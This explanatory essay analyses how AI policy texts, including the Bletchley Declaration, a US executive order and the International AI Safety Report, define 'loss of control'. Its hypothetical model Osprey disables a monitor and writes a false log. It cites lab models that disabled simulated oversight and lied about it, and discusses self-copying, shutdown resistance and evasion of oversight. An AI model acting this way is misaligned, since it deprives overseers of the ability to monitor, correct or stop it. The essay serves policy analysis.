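# What "loss of control" means in AI policy texts

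## Four things the phrase can mean

"Loss of control" is a term in AI policy for situations in which people can no longer direct advanced AI systems, or can no longer direct their own affairs because of such systems. It usually concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though each law sets its own threshold for which models count. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written the phrase into rules, and several AI companies have put it in their safety policies. Gruetzemacher notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) that nobody has settled what it means.

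Some definitions cover incidents that others exclude. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research quote, describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, loss of control means that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an office assistant keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop, and an engineer cuts the power to stop it. This could count under the European wording, since the user could not reliably direct the model, but not under the report's, because the engineer regained control easily.

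Both definitions still involve a machine and some people trying to steer it. Elsewhere the phrase covers a leaked file, a recipe for a pathogen, or a parliament that approves whatever the software proposes. Asking who loses control, and over what, helps to tell these uses apart. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that existing work rarely explains what control is, and argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. They also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world in the ways people want, either of which can happen without the other.

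| Meaning | Who loses control | Over what | By what process | Can they regain it? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI acting against its developers | The developer, and anyone else who tries to stop the system | What the system does | The system pursues ends its developers did not intend, and resists or evades correction | Yes, while shutdown still works; perhaps not with a far more capable system | Alignment research, monitoring, shutdown |
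| 2. Developers losing track of models | The developer | Where copies are, who runs them, what they do | Theft, leaks, public release, or a system copying itself | Seldom, once copies sit on other people's machines | Security, tracking of copies |
| 3. States losing control of proliferation | Governments | The spread of dangerous capabilities and weapons knowledge | Models bring the capability to people who lacked it | Not over the knowledge; partly over materials and equipment | Non-proliferation measures |
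| 4. Humanity losing influence | People collectively | The economy, culture and government | People hand over work and decisions until they cannot take them back | Early on, yes; less as skills and institutions wither | Reform of institutions |

**AI acting against its developers.** Chin and colleagues observe that discussions of the risk are usually about this case, particularly a takeover by capable, misaligned systems. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a poor substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers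 trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the original spot.

The coin experiment did not involve loss of control, which would also require a system capable of undermining human control and a setting that gave it the chance. There are therefore two kinds of remedy. Alignment research addresses the mismatch, while monitoring and shutdown are for when the mismatch persists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that developers might also control a misaligned one with sufficient safety measures. Whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system is disputed. The paper grades 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and self-copying,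 and judges loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the experiments were artificial, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade is a poor guide to what the systems of late 2026 can do.

**Developers losing track of models.** A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. A company can lose track of a model if a thief or an insider takes the weights, or if the company chooses to publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can take down a published model, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or upload it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make those people install a fix.

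So the useful work is to secure the weights and know who has access to them before any loss occurs. According to the same report, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is little reassurance, because the research the report cites suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers, and some of the repairs, such as those to hardware supply chains, would likely take years.

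**States losing control of proliferation.** In this sense, a government loses its ability to keep a dangerous capability in few hands. The usage has precedents outside AI. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in defence documents can mean an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon, or the theft of information, and that in the nuclear field it can mean the loss of licensed radioactive sources. Unlike a missing radioactive source, which a search party may find, a method cannot be retrieved once a stranger has read and understood it.

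Non-proliferation measures therefore try to keep the knowledge out of the model or to guard a later physical step. Developers can filter dangerous material from the training data, though this may also weaken useful abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as up to ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences added afterwards. Firms that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, so a state keeps some control even after the knowledge has spread. It is still hard to judge how near the danger is. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This uncertainty reflects the limits of testing as well as the models' abilities.

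**Humanity losing influence.** The main argument for this meaning comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could lose influence step by step without any AI system seizing power. Chin and colleagues summarise it as the economy, culture and states each potentially drifting away from human preferences because of their own incentives, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Many writers call this passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to systems they can no longer meaningfully oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control.

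Kulveit and colleagues propose institutional remedies, such as measuring how much influence people have lost and strengthening what remains. Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as "accidental" loss of control, alongside fast interactions between AI systems that outrun human oversight. For the whole class he instead prescribes circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions like the halts that stop trading in a falling stock market. Circuit breakers make sense for the fast interactions, because the trouble ends when someone breaks the connection. They are a poor fit for slow dependence, because a trading halt works when traders can resume the next morning, and people who have forgotten how to do a job cannot resume it when the machine stops.

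### One invented model, four losses

Imagine a company that has trained a frontier model, and call the model Osprey.

Osprey is running a long software job inside the company. A monitoring program is about to halt the job, so Osprey disables the program and writes a false log entry. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar behaviour in the laboratory, where some models given a goal to achieve "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and later made false statements about it.) The company has lost control of what Osprey does, though it still knows where Osprey is, because the only copy is on its own servers. Nobody has learned how to build a weapon, and no public body depends on the model.

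Now suppose that Osprey behaves well, but an employee sells its weights. The buyer runs it on rented machines to translate repair manuals. Osprey does what its operator asks, the manuals are harmless, and the buyer could easily switch to another translator. But the company no longer knows who is running its model, or for what purpose. Better security might have prevented this, but better alignment would have made no difference.

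Or a terrorist group opens an ordinary account, poses as a vaccine laboratory, and gets correct answers to a series of technical questions. Osprey is doing what its developers intended, because they built it to answer technical questions and never thought to exclude these. Nobody has taken the weights. The company can close the account within the hour, or switch Osprey off altogether, but the group will still have the answers, and the government's barrier against biological weapons will still be weaker.

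In the remaining variant, a finance ministry lets Osprey draft the national budget. The drafts are good, but some years later the ministry employs nobody who could write or check a budget, and ministers sign whatever Osprey produces. Nothing has been stolen, and Osprey has not disobeyed anyone. It would stop immediately if a minister ordered it to, but no minister does, because then there would be no budget. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI and makes the general point that hazards could follow even if every AI in a system operated exactly as its developers trained it.

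Each loss can lead to another. An Osprey that evades its monitor might also copy its weights to an outside server, and the company would then have lost track of the model too. Uuk and colleagues list this ability among those relevant to loss of control because it takes a system beyond its developer's infrastructure. Shutting down the original might not be enough, since Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system that responders have contained could leave dormant copies on other devices. Stolen weights could help someone build weapons, because a thief can remove the safeguards and has no reputation to protect by keeping them. The ministry's dependence would make any hidden misalignment far more dangerous. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British upper house, reports the view that loss of control could threaten human existence if an AI "was given or gained control" over weapons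 or financial systems. People give the AI control in the budget variant, while an Osprey that evades its developers might gain it on its own.

The remedies can also work against one another. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it for flaws, including misalignment, but the company can no longer trace the copies. A system that is aligned to its developer and faithfully follows the developer's rules may refuse a user's instructions, as Uuk and colleagues note, even if that user is the finance minister.

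Real models are hard to sort in the same way. Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws, which is in effect a non-proliferation measure. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to treat the model as a loss-of-control problem, not solely as a misuse problem.

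### Ambiguity and vagueness

Readers of these texts face both ambiguity and vagueness. A phrase is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "bank" does for rivers and for money, and vague if it has one meaning with an unclear threshold, as "tall" does. In the nuclear field, "loss of control" is ambiguous because it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. These differ in kind, not just in seriousness, and so do the four meanings in AI policy.

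Even within a single meaning, it is unclear how badly a system must misbehave before its developers have lost control of it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies, and an AI policy practitioner interviewed for it found that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". Stix and colleagues give a harder case, a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They judge that such unreliability would fall under the European code's definition but not under the one in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which required "no clear path to regaining control".

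They propose a scale with three levels. "Deviation" covers harm below roughly $1.4 billion, a figure they adapt from an American threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control is more serious but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also has a scale, with five warning levels that start at normal operation and rise as signs of trouble move from research settings into everyday use.

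Scales like these reduce vagueness but not ambiguity. Stix and colleagues, for example, exclude human disempowerment from their scope, so a government that had the budget variant in mind could not place it on their scale, however finely the scale was divided. Vagueness and ambiguity would also lead to different disputes between governments that had signed the same sentence. If they shared one vague meaning, they would argue over whether an incident was serious enough to count, but if they held different meanings, they might not be looking at the same incident. One would want inspectors to test whether a laboratory can shut its model down, and the other would want a list of everyone who holds a copy.

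## The Bletchley Declaration, 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the opening day 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. New Zealand joined almost a year later. The document lists only "the countries represented" and places no legal duty on anyone, although news reports said the countries had signed it and "signatories" is a convenient word for them.

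In a press release that day, the UK government (2023) said the agreement established "a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks posed by frontier AI". But the declaration's agenda includes "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks", which suggests that the countries thought much of that work still lay ahead.

The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "control" twice, but never in the phrase "loss of control". The participating countries named two possible sources of serious risk from frontier AI: "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

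The hosts had been blunter before the guests arrived. Their introduction to the event, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named misuse and "loss of control risks" as the two subjects of the meeting, and said that the control risks could come from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". In the agreed text "loss" has gone, "risks" has become "issues", and "our values and intentions" has shrunk to "human intent". The published documents do not show who asked for these changes. They do make the sentence easier to accept, because a government can admit to an issue of control without conceding that anyone might lose it. (European legislators later reused the phrase in the AI Act.)

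### What the sentence leaves open

"Human intent" can refer to the conflicting intentions of different people. If a government orders chatbots to refuse questions about a banned book and a developer complies, the developer's chatbot follows the government's intent but frustrates that of a reader who asks about the book. Officials in Washington and Beijing could both approve the sentence while disagreeing about which of these people an AI system should obey.

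The Declaration also leaves unclear what people would lose control over. After the sentence about control, it says the countries are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". "Such risks" covers both misuse and issues of control. Misuse in biotechnology is easy to picture, but the Declaration gives no example of an unintended control problem there. It might be an AI system that runs laboratory equipment and doesn't stop when ordered to. Or it might be a model that gives a stranger a recipe its developer never meant to release, which would be closer to states losing control of proliferation.

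The word "unintended" separates loss of control from misuse, and this distinction works well unless a person intends the loss. If a terrorist instructs a system to copy itself and resist shutdown, the developer cannot stop the system, but the terrorist intended that result. A finance ministry that comes to depend on AI for its budget raises the opposite difficulty, because nobody chose the dependence even though officials chose every step that led to it.

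The wording rules out some meanings of "loss of control", or at least fits them poorly. Developers losing track of models through stolen weights is a security problem, while the phrase is about alignment. Terrorists gaining weapons knowledge belongs more naturally under "intentional misuse", which appears in the same sentence. The most natural reading is AI acting against its developers, and humanity losing influence is a possible one.

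Early readers still understood the declaration quite differently. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, recommended the paragraph to people who worry that AI could threaten human existence. An article in the trade publication ITPro, *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, summarised the declaration as covering three areas of risk (cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation) and left control off the list.

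Cui and Chen (2023) give the strangest reading in *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* ("As the first AI summit closes, can the Bletchley Declaration prevent an 'AI mutiny'?"), an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They translate the relevant words as 无意识控制, roughly "unconscious control", and drop the part about alignment with human intent. Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told them that flawed training data can lead a model to produce new falsehoods that people believe, and that such "AI hallucination" is a case of unconscious control. Cui and Chen's example of a mutiny is an industrial robot in South Korea that killed a worker because it could not tell him from a box of produce.

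A chatbot that makes things up is an unreliable product, but neither it nor a robot with poor vision fits any of the four meanings of loss of control. Yao was speaking for herself in a newspaper, though, so her explanation is not evidence of what Chinese negotiators understood at Bletchley. Government publications from the time are a better source for that.

### What three governments wrote on their own

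The UK government wrote the most about loss of control. Its discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published in October 2023 with a notice that it is not official policy, has a section headed "Loss of control" that describes two routes. In the first, people hand important decisions to AI systems and find it increasingly difficult to take them back. In the second, AI systems actively seek influence and reduce human control. The two can combine, since a system that people have already given many decisions has less control left to take.

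The handover begins when organisations use AI systems because they are cheaper than people or at least as effective. Once production depends on the systems, bringing people back becomes expensive. Advanced systems may also change the things they manage in ways nobody understands, which makes removing the systems dangerous. Society could then drift against its own long-term interests without any developer intending it, and as with climate change, many people might see it happening and still struggle to stop it. The British paper described this loss of human influence more than a year before Kulveit and colleagues published their argument about gradual disempowerment. One difference is that the British paper is about handing control to misaligned systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase consumption of extremist content. Better alignment would therefore help more here than in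 the case of the finance ministry, whose AI did good work.

The active route requires an AI system to have both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition might come from a goal its developers did not intend, or from the instructions of a person, such as a terrorist or someone who regards AI as humanity's natural successor. So the British counted deliberate instruction by a person as a source of loss of control, although the declaration's word "unintended" seems to make that case misuse.

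The paper lists early signs that AI systems may be able to manipulate people, hack computers and copy themselves. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. The paper concluded that the systems of 2023 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control, and emphasised that experts disagreed about whether later ones would be. AI has progressed rapidly in the three years since, so the conclusion about capability applies only to the systems of that time.

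The UK government's paper also deals with stolen weights and with open models that people run in private, but as difficulties that could aggravate many risks. It puts biological and chemical weapons under misuse. The writers therefore had developers losing track of models and states losing control of proliferation in front of them, and called neither of them loss of control. (They do use the phrase once more, in a passage on cyberattacks, for people who lose control over their personal data.)

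The summit programme was divided in much the same way. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a roundtable on "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI" discussed systems that might evade human oversight and how society could avoid relying on AI too much. Its participants considered restrictions on frontier development and "potentially even a pause" in some of it, neither of which the declaration mentions. Another roundtable, on unpredictable advances in capability and chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, noted that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release.

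*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), the American text, had legal force, unlike the British paper and the declaration. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The clause on control is part of its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large, general-purpose model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

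The clause does not specify who does the evading. It fits a model that deceives its testers, but also a money launderer who uses a model to deceive auditors. The sentence after the definition gives some support to the second reading, because it mentions safeguards that try to stop users "from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". But companies also had to report what their safety tests revealed about a model's potential for "self-replication or propagation", which officials would be unlikely to ask about if they were concerned only with misuse by people. AI acting against its developers is the more natural reading, though the text allows both.

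The order also imposed duties related to two other meanings of loss of control. Companies that developed such models had to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected, which addresses developers losing track of models. They also had to report test results on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop or acquire. Until officials set a different threshold, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. A further provision directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The test reports and cloud rules concern states losing control of proliferation. The order uses the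 words "human control" only in reference to evasion. On humanity losing influence, it contains little beyond a warning that irresponsible use of AI could "displace and disempower workers", which it treats as a matter of labour policy.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. It had been in force for less than fifteen months.

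China had launched its own proposal in October 2023, at an international forum on its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The English text of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states that organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, used almost exactly these words at Bletchley, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). China's ambassador to the United Nations had already stressed human control at the Security Council in July, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) shows.

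The initiative describes no AI system that resists anyone, although "under human control" could refer to AI acting against its developers, and most Western readers probably took it that way. The same sentence calls for developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the accuracy of their data, and build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. Most of these requirements could also apply to ordinary machines such as lifts. The list fits a concern about machines that merely work badly as well as one about machines that rebel, which is close to Yao's reading of the declaration.

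The initiative also involves a kind of control that the four meanings do not capture. The Chinese government objects to the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in another country's internal affairs, which would give foreigners some of a state's control over its own society. Liang Huaixin, a scholar of international relations whom Cui and Chen interviewed after the summit, similarly worried that Western countries might control or "capture" AI platforms. This resembles humanity losing influence in that people lose control of institutions, but here other people gain that control.

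The Chinese initiative calls on countries to work together against misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, but it also says that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, opposes barriers to the AI supply chain, and asks for AI technologies to be publicly available "under open-source terms". On the same day that Zeng's roundtable discussed models that cannot be recalled, Wu repeated the appeal for open source at Bletchley, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. A government chiefly concerned about untraceable models, or about the spread of their capabilities, would have attached conditions to that appeal.

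### Did the signatories mean different risks?

| Meaning | UK government's paper | American order | Chinese initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting against its developers | "Loss of control", where systems seek influence | "Evasion of human control", probably by the model | AI must stay "under human control"; no threat described |
| Developers losing track of models | A difficulty that aggravates other risks | Reports on who holds the weights | Technology that people can trace, but also open-source release |
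| States losing control of proliferation | Misuse | Reports on weapons tests; proposed reports on foreign cloud customers | Cooperation against terrorist misuse, but opposition to technology barriers |
| Humanity losing influence | "Loss of control", where people hand over decisions | A warning about workers | No direct mention |

The word "control" mostly appears in the same row of this table, which suggests that the rivals had similar risks in mind when they agreed to "issues of control". The American order, the Chinese initiative and the British paper all use it in a way that fits AI acting against its developers, and the British paper also uses it for humanity losing influence. None of the three uses "human control" or "loss of control" for leaked models or the spread of weapons.

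The American government wanted to know who possessed model weights, and the Chinese government wanted AI technologies to be open. This sharp disagreement was about security and trade, and it would have existed even if nobody at Bletchley had mentioned control. The declaration took no position on who should hold models.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the signatories understood the same risk with different breadth and seriousness. A British official who had read the discussion paper might have thought of both machines that deceive their makers and a society that can no longer do without such machines. Tests and reliable off switches would help with deception but would do little about dependence, as the finance ministry found. An American official who worked from the order would have had little reason to think of dependence. A Chinese official could have had something like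 product quality in mind, although the only evidence for this is the words around "human control" in the initiative and one professor's remark.

Much of this argument relies on what governments left out, which is weak evidence. An executive order about company reports would probably omit the slow decline of human institutions whatever its drafters believed, since a company cannot report on it. The Chinese initiative is about a page of principles and explains hardly any of the risks it mentions. The hosts also published their scope paper, which included the term "loss of control", before the summit and gave the subject its own roundtable, so Chinese delegates had every opportunity to notice if their idea of control was different.

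Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI, took the declaration as evidence of an international consensus that frontier systems pose significant risks, with the potential for catastrophe if developers neglect safety (*Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, 2023). That seems right, but governments can agree that a technology is dangerous without agreeing on how they would lose control of it.

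Perhaps the countries had no need to agree on a meaning, because the declaration imposed no obligations on them. In it they affirm, recognise, encourage and resolve, and acknowledge that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It provided for no inspections to check whether a country's models had issues of control. China could gain a place in the discussion, and Britain could announce an agreement that included China, whatever either government believed about the risk. If this is correct, the declaration is poor evidence of whether the countries understood "issues of control" in the same way. Diplomats sometimes choose open wording to get past a dispute, but they may also leave a phrase open because nobody cares enough to dispute the meaning.

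On the second day of the summit, a smaller group endorsed a more demanding text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement about governments and AI companies working together. It names ten countries, including the United States but not China or India, along with the European Union and a number of companies. The shorter list fits the idea that the declaration attracted many signatories because it required nothing of them. But the list would also be shorter if the hosts had invited only friendly governments and companies on the second day, so it is weak evidence.

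At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers again adopted a non-binding text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but this time they described the control problem in some detail. They wrote that models might be able or inclined to evade human oversight, such as by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying or adapting themselves without explicit human approval. Separately, they named the danger that a model could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also agreed to work towards thresholds for severe risk.

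This describes AI acting against its developers, and the example of self-copying shows how developers might lose track of a model. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it specifies what people would lose (oversight of the system) and how. It is still unclear whose approval a system would need.

Twenty-seven countries, including the United States, and the European Union signed the Seoul text. China did not, although it had accepted the vaguer Bletchley text. This seems to support the theory of divergent meanings, but little in the more precise Seoul wording appears to contradict China's own position. Its government had already said that AI must always remain under human control and that countries should cooperate against terrorist misuse. A wish to avoid new obligations doesn't obviously explain China's absence either, because the Seoul text was no more binding than the Bletchley text, though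 work on thresholds might have looked like a first step towards rules.

China may also have disliked the forum. China's initiative supports discussion of a new international AI institution within the United Nations, and Zeng told Cui and Chen after Bletchley that the UN was the most suitable platform for inclusive global governance. A government with this view could have stayed out of the Seoul statement without objecting to its language on human oversight.

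## The International AI Safety Report and humanity's loss of influence

China did not sign the Seoul text, but it took part in another project that grew out of Bletchley, where the countries at the summit agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The British government started the work and helps run the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

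Governments have limited say over the text. They nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to include and Bengio has final responsibility. Both editions carry a notice that they do not represent the views of any government. A country's "backing" therefore means mainly that it nominated someone to review the drafts, which it can do without accepting the report's definitions.

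For the 2025 edition, 30 countries nominated panel members, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The American nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce, and the Chinese nominee, Yi Zeng, had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. The 2026 edition names Zeng again and lists all of those countries except the United States. No reason is given beside the list, which begins with the word "including" and so may be incomplete. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and other American universities were still on the writing team, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers.

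### Active and passive loss of control

In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control ...". The report defines control as the ability to oversee a system, and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways.

A diagram in that edition divides loss of control into three kinds. It is passive if AI systems do not actively undermine human control, active and intended if they undermine it as someone designed or instructed them to, and active and unintended if they undermine it without such design or instruction. According to the caption, the field has no standard terminology, and other writers draw related distinctions, such as one between sudden "decisive" catastrophes and gradual "accumulative" ones.

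When the invented model Osprey disabled its monitor, the loss of control was active and unintended, the kind researchers have studied most. The other Osprey example, in which a finance ministry could no longer write its own budget, was passive. The stolen weights and the terrorists' fake vaccine laboratory don't belong in the diagram, because in neither case was an AI system outside its operator's control.

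The remaining kind of loss of control is active and intended. The word "unintended" in the Bletchley Declaration left it unclear whether a terrorist who orders a system to resist shutdown would count. The 2025 edition counts this as loss of control. A single person with a sufficiently capable system might cause it by telling the system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, including that person's own. Some people might do this on principle. The edition quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who holds that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Little work exists on safeguards against such people, and nobody knows how many there are. The 2026 edition adds that people who grow attached to AI systems may also try to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons.

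Passive loss of control can happen in two ways. AI systems may make decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, as when a power grid's software reroutes electricity a thousand times a second. Or people may be able to oversee the decisions but stop doing so because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check, as when a benefits officer approves every file because the software is nearly always right. An employer can make the officer check a sample of files each week. The grid is a harder problem, since the operators would have to slow down software they bought for its speed.

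Competition makes both more likely, because a company or government may hand over more to AI than it would like to when its rivals are doing the same. The 2025 edition also cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. But it covers passive loss of control in a single paragraph, then spends the rest of the chapter on the active kind. It later says that the passive kind has "received particularly limited study".

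### What changed in the 2026 edition

A year later, the International AI Safety Report kept the first half of the definition but replaced the second with a requirement that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose Osprey has copied itself onto servers in every large data centre in the world. Everyone knows that switching off the data centres would stop it, but this would also shut down the hospitals and banks that rely on them. There is a clear path to regaining control, so the case arguably falls outside the 2025 definition, but the path is extremely costly, so it falls within the 2026 one. Or suppose Osprey locks out its developers on Monday, and nobody knows how to get back in until Thursday, when an engineer finds an old administrator password. On Tuesday there was no clear path to regaining control,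 as the 2025 definition requires. But regaining control was possible and would not have been extremely costly, so by the 2026 definition the developers had never lost it.

The old definition depends on what people can see at the time, and the new one on what recovery would really cost. An official who has to decide on Tuesday whether to declare an emergency could apply the old one more easily. The new one is better suited to planning, because engineers can estimate beforehand what it would take to shut down a widely copied system. The glossary of the 2026 edition still prints the old wording, probably by oversight, so two officials could quote the same document and disagree about whether Osprey counts. (The European code of practice, which asks only whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, would cover both examples.)

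The new wording also fits passive loss of control better than the old one did. The finance ministry has a clear path back to writing its own budgets, but that path is costly. The ministry would have to hire economists, train them for several years and put up with some bad budgets in the meantime.

Oddly, the 2026 report adopted this wording while narrowing the chapter to active loss of control. It reduced passive loss of control to a glossary definition and a footnote calling it a separate matter. Part of the subject moved to a new chapter, "Risks to human autonomy", which the footnote says "partly" discusses similar scenarios.

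That chapter is mostly about individuals. It uses "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. It discusses chatbots that flatter users, emotional dependence on AI companions and the effects of AI on mental health. These topics have little to do with whether a government can still carry out its own functions, such as writing a budget.

Some of the evidence does bear on how people might lose the ability to take work back from AI. In one clinical study, doctors who had used AI support for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment where 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Another study, of 666 people, linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores for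 critical thinking, but participants assessed themselves, and the study does not establish that the tools caused the lower scores. The tumour result is the most worrying for the ministry because it suggests that skills can fade within months, not only over a generation. But it is a single study of one task, and the hospital presumably had other doctors who could do the work.

Two sentences near the end of the chapter extend the discussion from people to institutions. Poorer decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers have no methods to detect or measure them.

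The 2025 edition had a chapter on how a few companies dominate the AI market, which warned that a single model could influence decisions across many organisations at once. The 2026 edition reduced this to a short passage about shared points of failure. It kept the chapter on jobs, which mentions that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital. The material on whether humanity could lose its influence is therefore spread across three places, none of which is labelled "loss of control".

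### How likely do experts think it is?

Neither edition's chapter on loss of control gives a numerical estimate of the risk. The 2025 edition describes three views, which are that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Sceptics argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

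The International AI Safety Report treated deployment as a separate factor for the first time. This factor covered how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels an AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it has permission to take. For example, a system that manages cloud servers has many more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot does. The report judged that the systems of the time could not sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. It also stated that the length of task AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a judgement based on the systems of 2025 would soon be out of date.

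This debate is only about active loss of control, and the sceptics' arguments do not apply to passive loss of control. A finance ministry can become dependent on software that cannot deceive anyone, if the software is good enough that people stop doing the work themselves. Monitoring also does not help if the people who receive the monitoring reports no longer understand them.

Dependence on AI makes a misaligned system more dangerous. A government that had spent years reducing that dependence would therefore also face less risk from active loss of control, even if it had never funded research on deception.

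### How people could lose influence without a takeover

"Gradual Disempowerment", a paper by Kulveit and five colleagues, gives the fullest account of how humanity could lose influence. It was published in the same month as the report's first full edition. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later joined the writing group for the report's second edition.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the premise that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests tolerably well, and that this needs explaining. People steer these systems openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need them to do the work, spread the ideas and fight the wars, even when nobody asks for their opinion. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to manage without it. If AI takes over these tasks, both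 kinds weaken.

The economy needs people as workers and as customers. A bakery pays its bakers, who spend their wages, and other businesses decide what to produce based on what people buy. Suppose machines bake the bread, keep the accounts and decide where to open the next branch. The money that used to pay staff then goes to whoever owns or supplies the machines. As people's share of income falls, so does their share of spending, and businesses turn to customers with more money, which may be other automated businesses buying chips and electricity.

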